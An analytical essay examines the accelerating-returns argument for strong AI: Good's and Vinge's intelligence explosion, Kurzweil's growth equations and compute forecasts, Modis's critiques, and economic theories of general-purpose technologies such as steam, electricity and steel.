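# Accelerating-Returns Arguments for Strong AI and the Industrial Revolution Analogy

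## The argument and its terms

The accelerating-returns argument for strong AI concerns when it will arrive. Its proponents grant that progress toward general AI is slow at first, but they expect it to speed up because each advance supplies better tools for making the next one. Many of them cite the Industrial Revolution and electrification as precedents. They say that once steam engines, electric motors and power grids were widespread, people invented new machines at a rate nobody could have predicted from the first engines. If AI follows the same course, forecasts based on the pace of the early decades will put the arrival of strong AI too late.

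"Strong AI" here means AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual work. Philosophers use the phrase differently, following John Searle, who introduced it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Neither sense implies the other. A machine might do everything a physicist does at her desk without understanding any of it, and Searle's opponents might be right about machine minds even if nobody ever builds a machine that capable. The argument about timing concerns only what machines can do, but the abilities required are not sharply defined. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that gave the argument its name, counts musical aptitude, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion among the "human levels" of capability, a much broader standard than intellectual work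 alone.

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as the example of their own time.

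Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, which economists usually measure as a share of firms, households or machine power. It is distinct from the invention that comes before it and the productivity gains that may come after. Decades can pass between the invention of a motor, the purchase of motors by most factories, and a rise in output per worker. Britain had steam engines in the late eighteenth century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early made up a small part of the economy. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) retells this finding.

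Invention and productivity can also diverge across the economy as a whole. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, described economists' bafflement at the figures for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. Economists had come to treat it as a measure of technical progress, yet it had almost disappeared just as major inventions were arriving in microelectronics, fibre optics, composite materials and biotechnology. People can therefore produce many new inventions without the economy speeding up, so poor productivity figures do not show that invention has stopped.

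### Where the argument comes from

The idea that thinking machines would soon surpass people is about as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) finds it in a 1951 remark by Alan Turing. He finds the more specific idea of an "intelligence explosion" in a 1959 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the main problem was the first step, building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had. His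 guess for the date was 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he argued more briefly that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will also surpass them at designing the next machine.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted the idea of this runaway, named it the Singularity, and compared it to a step in evolution. Natural selection tests designs in the world. People can test them in their heads, which is thousands of times faster for many problems, and machines would be faster still. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

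Good and Vinge are awkward sources for a claim about when strong AI will come. In both accounts, the runaway proper begins with a machine that already exceeds human intelligence, so it cannot speed up the development of a machine that merely equals it. That earlier acceleration has to come from something weaker than strong AI. Vinge described one version, the pairing of people with computers and networks, which he called intelligence amplification. Kurzweil made the idea into a general law of accelerating returns, in which people use the more capable methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so the rate of progress rises (the next section gives his formulas). His example is computer-aided design, which lets engineers develop the next generation of computers more quickly than the last.

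The analogy with the Industrial Revolution also has other sources. David, an economic historian, compared the dynamo with the computer to explain a productivity puzzle, but he was not writing about machine intelligence. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT divided industrial history into a first age, in which machines replaced muscle, and a second, in which they replace brain power. The economist Carlota Perez discusses this division in P2P Foundation's *Two Machine Ages*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the version that is easiest to reuse, in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post. In his example, a farmer adds electricity from the grid to a hand pump and gets an electric pump. Kelly said that repeating this thousands or tens of thousands of times was the formula that brought the Industrial Revolution.

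Kurzweil himself makes rather little use of the Industrial Revolution. He says that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, but this comparison depends heavily on how one counts. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he uses railways as a warning against expecting too much too soon, likening the railway frenzy of the 1830s to the Internet bubble. His best-known prediction, a singularity in 2045, also owes little to industrial history. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the date as largely an extrapolation from computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much computation it would take to upend society.

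### The premises

No single author wrote down the argument that follows. It is a reconstruction from several of them, and they would not all sign it.

1. Work on general AI is at, or has just left, the slow early stage that is usual for such technologies.
2. Once a general-purpose technology is widespread, inventions multiply.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. The added inventions improve AI itself, and not only its uses.

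The conclusion is that forecasts extended from the early pace come out too late.

One of Kurzweil's examples of the slow early stage is the sequencing of the human genome. In 1990, he writes, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they expected the whole to take a century or longer. At a constant pace it would have taken ten thousand years. If the yearly output doubles instead, the total after fourteen years is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 8,192 = 16,383 ten-thousandths, which is more than the whole genome, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The example shows how badly a linear projection can mislead. However, the biochemists knew how much genome there was to read, while nobody knows how much work general AI requires.

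Kelly, who supplied the electric pump example, objected to this premise on his blog, The Technium, arguing that an exponential curve looks the same from every point along it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. Kurzweil answered in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the curve may look the same while its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, a few thousand scientists took an interest. The network's later growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million was far more transformative.

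That seems right about the Internet, but the reply changes the premise by using "slow" to mean that progress has few visible effects, rather than that progress itself is slow. Estimating when strong AI will arrive also requires knowing how far up the curve it sits, which cannot be worked out from the curve's shape. The writers also tend to place the bend near their own time. In 1962, Good expected AI research to expand exponentially over the next eight years or so, and in 2005 Kurzweil thought that technology was just beginning to reach the "knee of the curve".

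The premise is easier to defend if it is applied to particular methods instead of to an exponential. Kurzweil says that each method follows an S-curve, with very slow growth, then very rapid growth, then a levelling off. An S-curve has a real slow stage at the start, but because it also levels off, a proponent who relies on the slow start must add that a new method will take over whenever the current one stops improving. Kurzweil does add this, and counts at least four such transitions in the history of computing.

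Kelly's pump illustrates the second premise. Nobody had to reinvent the grid for each device; a farmer or tinkerer needed only to notice a hand tool and add a motor. How much invention actually rose is a historical question, and the answer may differ between steam, electricity and computers. On the third premise, Kishtainy thinks AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and a new "method of invention", a technique that produces further inventions. He also uses the same history to argue that AI will change the economy slowly, since the full effects of earlier technologies of this kind came only after broad economic reorganisation.

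People tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion fails without it. The premise is that the inventions AI makes possible will speed up AI research itself. Cheap electric motors led to washing machines, but washing machines did not help engineers build better dynamos. Even if electrification had led to ten thousand such inventions and transformed domestic life, someone forecasting the efficiency of dynamos from their past improvement could have ignored them all and lost very little accuracy. In the same way, AI could lead to many new medicines, games and accounting programs while AI research continued at its old speed. The first three premises would all be true, and the cautious forecaster would still have the date of strong AI about right.

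One can object that washing machines did help a little, because selling electricity to run them helped pay for better generators. Kurzweil allows for this. In his law, better tools help make better tools, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more resources for its own improvement. But spending on a technology cannot outgrow the economy forever, so this second feedback loop has a limit that the first may lack. The argument therefore has its full force only if AI does some of the work of designing AI. Computers are a better precedent than dynamos because engineers use computers to design new ones.

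Vinge seems to have recognized how much the Singularity depends on automating hardware design. In his scenario where it fails to happen, hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work. People have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress.

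Even if all four premises hold, the argument counts only against forecasts that extend the early pace in a straight line. It does not give a date, and it gives no reason to think that a forecast that already assumes exponential growth, such as Kurzweil's, is still too late. Enthusiasts have also predicted advances too early, as Good did with his date of 1978. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would be available in five to ten years, but they were not.

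### Three claims about invention

"Inventions multiply" can mean that invention rises while a technology spreads, that it stays high afterwards, or that its rate keeps rising. Writers switch between these meanings. Suppose a country produces 100 notable inventions a year before electrification, and 150 a year during the thirty years in which electricity spreads. In year thirty-one, the rate would fall back under the first meaning, stay at about 150 under the second, and rise further under the third.

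The figure might drop back to 100. Electricity would then have brought 1,500 extra inventions and greatly changed how people live, but with no lasting effect on the pace of invention. Kelly's formula roughly implies this outcome if the stock of things to electrify is limited, because once every hand pump has a motor, there are none left to convert. Or the figure might stay at 150, because electric tools and laboratories have made inventors permanently more productive. The pace would then be higher but still constant. Returns would be accelerating only in a third case, where the figure goes on to 160, 175 and 195 because each year's inventions help to produce more the next year.

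A historian who counts inventions during the thirty years of diffusion will see the same rise in all three cases, so the count cannot be used to tell them apart. Even a longer record can be misleading. If steam, electricity and computers each brought a temporary burst of invention, and each burst began before the previous one had faded, the series would look like a lasting rise until a burst faded with no new one to replace it.

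The conclusion about forecasts needs only the weakest of these claims. Even a temporary burst would make a straight-line forecast of strong AI too late, if the burst improves AI itself and strong AI arrives before it fades. The runaway that Good and Vinge described requires much more, because the rate of invention has to keep rising and the machines have to cause the rise.

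## What accelerating returns means in numbers

Kurzweil set out the mathematics of his law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He works it through for computers, using two quantities. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, in calculations per second. W is "world knowledge", by which he means what people know about designing and building computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to their knowledge at a rate proportional to speed:

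V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W. The solution is W = W0e^(c1c2t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary compound growth. If c1c2 is 0.05, knowledge and speed both grow about 5 percent a year and double roughly every fourteen years.

To get faster growth than this, Kurzweil adds money. He lets N, the resources people devote to computing, grow exponentially as N = c3e^(c4t), and makes the gain in knowledge proportional to N times V:

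dW/dt = c1c2c3e^(c4t)W

The percentage growth rate of knowledge, c1c2c3e^(c4t), now grows exponentially too, so knowledge grows double-exponentially. If knowledge starts out growing at 5 percent a year and resources grow at 3 percent, knowledge will be growing at 10 percent a year after 23 years and at 20 percent after 46.

The second exponential comes entirely from N. Engineers have more money to spend on calculations, but they learn no more from each one than before. N cannot outgrow the economy forever, and cheaper computing does not always lead people to spend more on it. In *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), the economist John Quiggin explained that total spending rises only if demand responds more than proportionally to the fall in price. He thought it had so far, though not by a lot.

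Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because it adds the effects of innovations, which tend to multiply one another. A better circuit design and a better algorithm, for example, each multiply a computer's speed. He may well be right, but the second equation is the one that needs defending, because it has no term for the number of engineers or the difficulty of the next improvement. It implies that doubling the speed of computers doubles the rate at which people learn how to build them, however hard the remaining problems are.

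### The feedback exponent

A more general equation is dW/dt = cW^a. The feedback exponent, a, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds the making of new knowledge. Kurzweil's simple model sets a = 1. Each doubling of W multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(a−1), so the rate falls by 29 percent if a is 0.5, stays the same if a is 1, and rises by 41 percent if a is 1.5. If a is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, which is t = 1/((a−1)c) when W starts at 1.

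Every case in the table starts at W = 1 with initial growth of 5 percent a year (c = 0.05). The last column is the double-exponential example above, with resources growing at 3 percent a year.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | Double-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
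| 40 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite | 47.8 |

After ten years the highest figure is about 15 percent above the lowest, and nobody can measure technological knowledge precisely enough to detect that difference. Even after twenty years, the last two columns differ by less than 2 percent. After forty years, one is infinite and the other is 48. Someone with twenty years of excellent data could therefore fit either curve and get very different forecasts for the next twenty.

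The statement "each stage supplies better tools for the next" is true of every column. With a = 0.5, the yearly gain in knowledge doubles over the forty years, from 0.05 to 0.10, while the percentage growth rate halves. The law as stated in words can therefore hold even when percentage growth slows. Predicting a runaway requires knowing the exponent, which will be lower if ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and may be higher if machines take over the research.

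Kurzweil considers exponents above 1 and notes that even dW/dt = W^2 leads to infinity at a definite date. He rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. He instead suggests a network effect that adds a term proportional to W log W. Growth then outpaces any fixed percentage rate but does not become infinite in finite time. The objection from finite resources is sound, but it applies to any curve that rises forever, including his own, and it does not help identify which curve growth follows before the limits take effect.

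### Forty-nine machines and five S-curves

The best evidence for the law comes from Kurzweil's graph of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing in 2001. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. The formula he fitted to them is

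calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives roughly one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The implied doubling time shrinks from about four years to just over fourteen months across the century.

*The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review by the physicist Modis (2006), objects to how Kurzweil judges his fits. Kurzweil prints a correlation coefficient on his exponential graphs, but a steep line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, even though either would describe the other terribly. Modis also noticed that the double exponentials appear only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. In his view, performance and price each follow an S-curve, and the ratio of two S-curves can grow faster or slower than an exponential, depending on the curves. These are fair warnings about extrapolation, but they do not make the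 growth itself doubtful, since it covers more than fourteen orders of magnitude.

The machines belong to five successive technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve, and he gets continuing exponential growth by joining the curves end to end. Suppose each technology improves speed per dollar a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls. Five in a row multiply it by 10^15 in a century, which looks like steady growth of 41 percent a year on a graph of the whole period. If the sixth arrives ten years late, speed per dollar stays flat for those ten years.

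The chain therefore depends on successors arriving in time. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) expects them to, because investors fund a maturing technology's replacement, which is usually already working in some niche. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes through the 1950s until, in about 1960, they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. The mechanism is plausible, but four successful transitions are limited evidence for a law.

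Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and the Italian railways spread in three waves. Both processes levelled off. Levelling off is hard to foresee, a difficulty similar to the one with the exponents. At 10 percent of its ceiling, an S-curve is only 10 percent below the exponential it began as. Modis considers the two curves clearly distinguishable once the S-curve reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling, which is then between seven and eight times the current level.

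Kurzweil accepts that computing has a ceiling, but he and Modis disagree about how high it is. In his reply, published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil puts it trillions of times higher than present performance, based on how much matter and energy a computation requires. Stable elements and Italian towns are limited in number, so they are poor guides to computing. Modis has tried to estimate the ceiling from the "knee" where an exponential starts to look explosive, and concluded in 2006 that computers would never exceed 10^25 operations a second, against Kurzweil's 10^50 and beyond. But Modis himself says that an exponential has no knee, and a ceiling can't be measured from a point that moves when the graph is rescaled.

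### The forecast for 2023

The fitted formula also forecasts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, which people can now check. Kurzweil estimates that this is the capacity needed to reproduce what every region of the human brain does.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or a little over $1,000 in 2005 dollars. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 83 trillion operations a second at ordinary single precision, about 1/120 of the forecast. At eight-bit precision, which is coarser but adequate for running many neural networks, it performs about 660 trillion, about 1/15 of the forecast. The second comparison is probably fairer to Kurzweil, who said in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assumed neural-network calculations were at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. His curve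 reaches 83 trillion in 2016 and 660 trillion in 2019, so the card was between three and seven years late.

That is a respectable result for a forecast spanning more than six orders of magnitude, but the distinctive part of his law, a doubling time that keeps falling, failed. The law required a doubling time of about eleven months by 2023. Starting from his fitted value for 2000, the card represents a doubling every eighteen months at single precision, or every fifteen at eight-bit precision. Nvidia's next flagship, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, cost $1,999 and performed about 105 trillion single-precision operations a second, almost exactly as many per dollar as the earlier card.

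Kurzweil wrote that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and that the circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in that time, or doubled every year. Circuit speed then largely stopped increasing. In a comment on the review by John Q, John Mashey pointed out that Intel's chips had reached about 3 gigahertz in 2002 and that doubling every two years would have taken them to 90 or 100 by 2012. They were still near 3. Engineers turned to running many processors side by side, which works very well for graphics but requires programmers to divide up the work.

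How much this matters for strong AI is less clear. Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the brain's functions would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19. The card already exceeds 10^14 at eight-bit precision. If speed doubles every eighteen months from the card's single-precision figure, a $1,000 machine would not reach 10^19 until the late 2040s. The $1,000 budget is also only a convention, since an AI developer can buy more than one card.

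Kurzweil also says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that software is improving too. In his reply to Modis he cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. This is one well-chosen problem, but it shows how a forecast based only on hardware could also be too late.

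### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is not about computers. He says that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He bases this on a rate of progress that doubles every decade. Adding up a century of such growth gives

(10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

He adds that the doubling is speeding up, which would more than make up the difference. Even a constant doubling time of nine and a half years gives 20,200, but a doubling time of twenty years gives only about 900. The total depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody has measured for progress in general.

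Kurzweil also gives a version in smaller steps, which Bess retells in *Appendix L*. In this version, the twentieth century's achievements equal twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and people will match them in fourteen years, then again in seven. Bess objects that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. It does if the intervals keep halving, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... adds up to 28, so progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

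A deeper problem is that "a year of progress" is not a defined unit. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) compares futurists' talk of speed to a speedometer for science, and argues that progress on a problem like the Riemann hypothesis is zero until somebody solves it. That goes too far, since mathematicians do prove partial results. The objection is reasonable for the 20,000 years of progress, but it doesn't apply to calculations per second, which is a defined unit.

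The closest thing to a measurement of accelerating returns is a list of milestones. Kurzweil's chart *Countdown to Singularity* plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, from the early history of life to modern technology. Kurzweil credited fifteen independent lists of events, but Modis, who had collected the data, said the lists were not independent. One was an average of thirteen others. Modis had made up another himself and supplied all the dates for a third, and a fourth came from a biology professor's class assignment.

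In Modis's method, the amount of change depends heavily on which events are chosen. He reduced 302 events to 28 clusters and assumed that all the clusters were equally important. He defined importance as the change an event brings multiplied by the wait until the next one, so change equals one divided by the wait. DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy are grouped at 1950, and the Internet and the human genome at 1995, so the change at 1950 is 1/45. If he had included the 1969 moon landing, the wait would have been 19 years and the change more than twice as large.

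People also remember recent events better. Suppose a historian's list has fewer events the further back it goes, with events 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ago, and so on. The gap between each event and the next is half the event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. After a woman told Modis he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he conceded that this bias toward recent events could explain the whole pattern.

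The blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's line to the present in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and found that the singularity should already be imminent, not forty years away. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the charts show only past acceleration. But if selective memory can produce the line, the charts do not establish even past acceleration. As *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out, the line also corresponds to a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The rate of milestones then grows with a feedback exponent of a = 2, the kind of growth Kurzweil rejects in his appendix.

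Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, claims that events have ruled out the exponential. An exponential fitted to his 28 milestones predicted five more, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by his count none has occurred. His S-curve puts the next in 2033 and the one after in 2078. But Modis both chose the original milestones and decides whether new ones have occurred. Someone who includes gene editing or large language models will get a different count, and without a unit for measuring milestones there is no way to tell who is right.

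### Computing and everything else

In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the law applies to "all of technology", though he thought it could be measured most precisely in information technology. By 2012, when he answered Modis, he had narrowed it to the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. Modis had argued that US economic output was already departing from exponential growth. Kurzweil replied that output, population and nuclear power are not information technologies and have nothing to do with his thesis. That reply is somewhat unfair to Modis, because the appendix to Kurzweil's book says that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially too.

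The narrower law is easier to defend, and it still covers AI. But steam engines no longer support it, and neither does a chart that includes the invention of agriculture. It also doesn't imply that invention in general is speeding up. John Quiggin wrote in his review that technological change outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl. A haircut takes as long as it did a century ago, and his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

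Quiggin thought that if digital methods replace older ones in one industry after another, each industry will start to improve at something like the speed of computing. He thought this had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990. But if computers only do the same jobs faster and more cheaply, they will end up almost free, and the rest of the economy will carry on as before.

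## What makes a technology general-purpose

Whether cheap computing changes the rest of the economy depends on the uses people in other industries invent for it. The theory of general-purpose technologies is meant to explain that response. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology by three traits: it spreads widely, improves steadily and helps inventors. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) calls these traits pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning.

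A technology is general-purpose only if it is widely used, keeps improving, and leads to new inventions in the industries that use it. Zips are used in trousers, tents and suitcases, and they work much better than they did in the 1890s, but they aren't general-purpose because a better zip gives tent makers very little to invent.

### How each side encourages the other

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, invention in a core technology, such as the transistor, and invention in the sectors that apply it make each other more worthwhile. When transistors become smaller and cheaper, a hearing-aid firm can profit by designing a model that fits inside the ear. The new model increases transistor sales, which gives transistor makers a reason to spend money on the next improvement. That improvement also benefits radio makers, who did not contribute to it. Designing a better transistor costs the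 same whether one industry buys it or twenty, so each new application increases the return on improving the transistor.

Both sides will nevertheless invest too little, because each ignores some of the benefit to the other. Suppose a better transistor would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $3 million to each of five industries. The total benefit is $15 million, so it is worth developing. But if the transistor maker can collect only half of that through its prices, it expects $7.5 million and drops the project. Charging more does not solve the problem, because customers who expect to lose most of their gains to a supplier will invent fewer uses for its product.

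The customers are in the same position. A hearing-aid firm will not spend $4 million on a new model that earns it $3 million, even if the extra transistor sales would lead to improvements worth another $2 million to radio makers. A large early buyer can make up part of the shortfall. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) includes such "launching customers" among the tools available to governments.

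A small example shows how far the mutual encouragement can go. It is an illustration and not Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own model. Let T be the effort a typical application sector puts into downstream invention, and let z be the quality of the core technology. The sector would make an effort of 1 anyway, and a better core makes it do more:

T = 1 + z

z = gT

Here g measures how strongly the application sectors' efforts lead to a better core. It rises with the number of adopting sectors, because more customers give the core's makers more reason to improve it. Putting the second equation into the first gives T = 1 + gT, so

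T = 1/(1 − g)

Total effort is 2 when g is 0.5, 5 when g is 0.8, and 10 when g is 0.9. At g = 0.5, the initial effort of 1 improves the core by 0.5. That prompts 0.5 more effort, which improves the core by another 0.25, and so on, so total effort is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2.

Wide adoption matters in this example because each additional sector raises effort by more than the one before. If every adopting sector adds 0.1 to g, the first raises effort by about 11 percent, while the ninth doubles it from 5 to 10. Underinvestment greatly reduces effort for the same reason. If g falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because firms cannot collect the full benefits, effort falls by half.

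Inventors' effort in the application sectors still levels off, at ten times its original level. Endless acceleration requires a g of 1 or more, so that each round of improvement prompts another at least as large. Wide adoption does not guarantee this, because an economy has only so many sectors and g will fall if the core becomes harder to improve.

However, the climb to the new level can look like acceleration for a long time. If the initial effort counts as the first round, effort reaches nine-tenths of its final level by the fourth round when g is 0.5, but not until the twenty-second when g is 0.9. If each round takes five years, because engineers have to redesign first the core and then the products, the climb takes more than a century when g is 0.9. Invention could therefore rise throughout a person's life and still level off later.

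### Sowing and reaping

The example leaves out the initial work of making a new technology useful, which is central to the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994). A new general-purpose technology is of little use until it has complements, such as machines designed to run on it. Developing these takes workers away from producing goods, and firms switch to the new technology only once enough complements exist. Output and productivity therefore grow slowly or even fall in the first phase, and growth picks up only in the second, after firms switch.

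Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year (the numbers are again invented). Ten of them spend five years developing electric machinery, and annual output falls from 100 to 90. Then all 100 work in production with the new machines and make 1.3 units each, which raises annual output to 130. The economy gives up 50 units over the five years and recovers them in less than two.

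In this example, invention rises before productivity does, since the ten developers do most of their inventing while output is low. Defenders of the accelerating-returns argument can therefore interpret poor productivity figures as a sign that people are still developing complements. But output would fall by just as much if people spent five years developing complements for a technology that never raises productivity, so a slump alone does not show that gains are coming.

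In a second paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996), sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and the series ends with a spell of sustained growth. As Nuvolari explains in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, growth in models of this kind fades once people have used up the scope for improving the core technology, and another wave needs another general-purpose technology.

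There is little evidence that sowing, the diversion of resources into developing a new technology, causes slumps. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, point out that American spending on research and development grew at a fairly steady pace after the Second World War, through booms and slumps alike. If sowing caused the slumps, that spending should have risen faster before or during them. They also mention David's alternative, that adoption has hidden costs because firms must reorganise and workers must learn new skills. Those costs would not appear in a research budget, so the steady growth in spending is not evidence against this explanation.

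Later theorists dropped the claim that a slump has to happen. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey say in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that slumps and surges were inevitable only in the early theories, which were designed to produce them. The growth model in Carlaw and Lipsey's *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* allows any number of general-purpose technologies to exist at once. When several overlap, the gains from an older one can hide the cost of developing complements for a newer one, so the economy as a whole may show neither a slump nor a surge.

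### Methods of invention

Some inventions are valuable mainly because they help people invent. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders inbreed several lines of corn for a few generations and cross them to get a high-yielding hybrid. A hybrid bred for Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so no single variety could spread across the country. But breeders could repeat the procedure to produce a new variety for each region.

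Such a method of invention does not have to be a general-purpose technology. Hybrid breeding transformed corn growing and later helped with other crops by making new varieties quicker to invent, but it was no use in shipbuilding. A general-purpose technology also does not have to be a method of invention. The electric motor made more devices worth inventing because it gave inventors a new component, but it did not help them think of those devices any faster. Kelly's farmer could use a motor in his pump, but he still had to think of the electric pump himself.

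Economists often combine pervasiveness and innovation spawning. Jovanovic and Rousseau remark that innovation spawning is in a sense a form of pervasiveness, because the technology has spread to invention as well. In the abstract of the published version, *General purpose technologies*, they define the term as "a new method of producing and inventing" with a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas (2016), in *Invention Machines*, separate the ideas more sharply by treating "invention machines" as a special class of general-purpose technologies. Their examples are instruments, which people use to manipulate matter, and computers, which they use to manipulate information. An engineer can use a computer as a component of a cash register and also as a tool for designing the next cash register.

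The fourth premise of the argument about strong AI, that AI speeds up AI research, asks for more than a method of invention, since a method may not apply to itself. Hybrid breeding gave farmers better corn for decades, but the better corn did not help anyone invent better ways of breeding. (Whether AI works as a method of invention for AI is a separate question, for a later section.)

### Steel, railways, machine tools and nanotechnology

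Economists wrote the criteria with steam, electricity and computers in mind, so those three unsurprisingly meet them, and less obvious cases are a better test.

Graham and Iacopetta argue that steel easily qualifies as a general-purpose technology. Steel is strong for its weight, so engineers could make machines smaller and faster, and shipbuilders could make more room for cargo. They cite its falling price, which had been £700 a ton in England in 1815, as evidence that it improved. They also cite production in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium as evidence that it spread. Those countries made about 125,000 tons in 1861, before the Bessemer process made steel cheap to produce in bulk, and 32 million tons in 1913. They describe this as an 83-fold increase, but on those figures it is about 256-fold.

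Steel's variety of uses, from ships and engines to buildings and household appliances, is better evidence that it was pervasive than its tonnage is. Tonnage does not show how many sectors were buying steel. If railway companies had bought all of it for rails, steel would have been pervasive only on railways.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also associated general-purpose technologies with a "generic function", such as the rotary motion of the steam engine, but steel has no obvious one. Graham and Iacopetta drop this requirement as too restrictive, and Bekar and colleagues leave it out partly to avoid fruitless arguments about what each technology's function is. Dropping it seems sensible if economists cannot settle even the steam engine's function. Steam engines at first only moved back and forth, and their main contribution may have been power that people could use anywhere.

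Bekar and colleagues count railways as general-purpose because, although railways have the single function of carrying things, nearly every industry has things to carry. The railways' effect on invention is harder to classify. A manufacturer who can sell to the whole country has more reason to develop a new product than one who can sell only to the next town, but the railway has not given her a new component or tool to develop it with.

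Steam power and railways are also hard to separate. Cave and colleagues trace the British locomotive to stationary steam engines, which George Stephenson encountered at a colliery and Richard Trevithick improved for pumping water out of Cornish tin mines. One can therefore treat the railway as an application of steam or as a general-purpose technology in its own right, but doing both counts the same downstream inventions twice.

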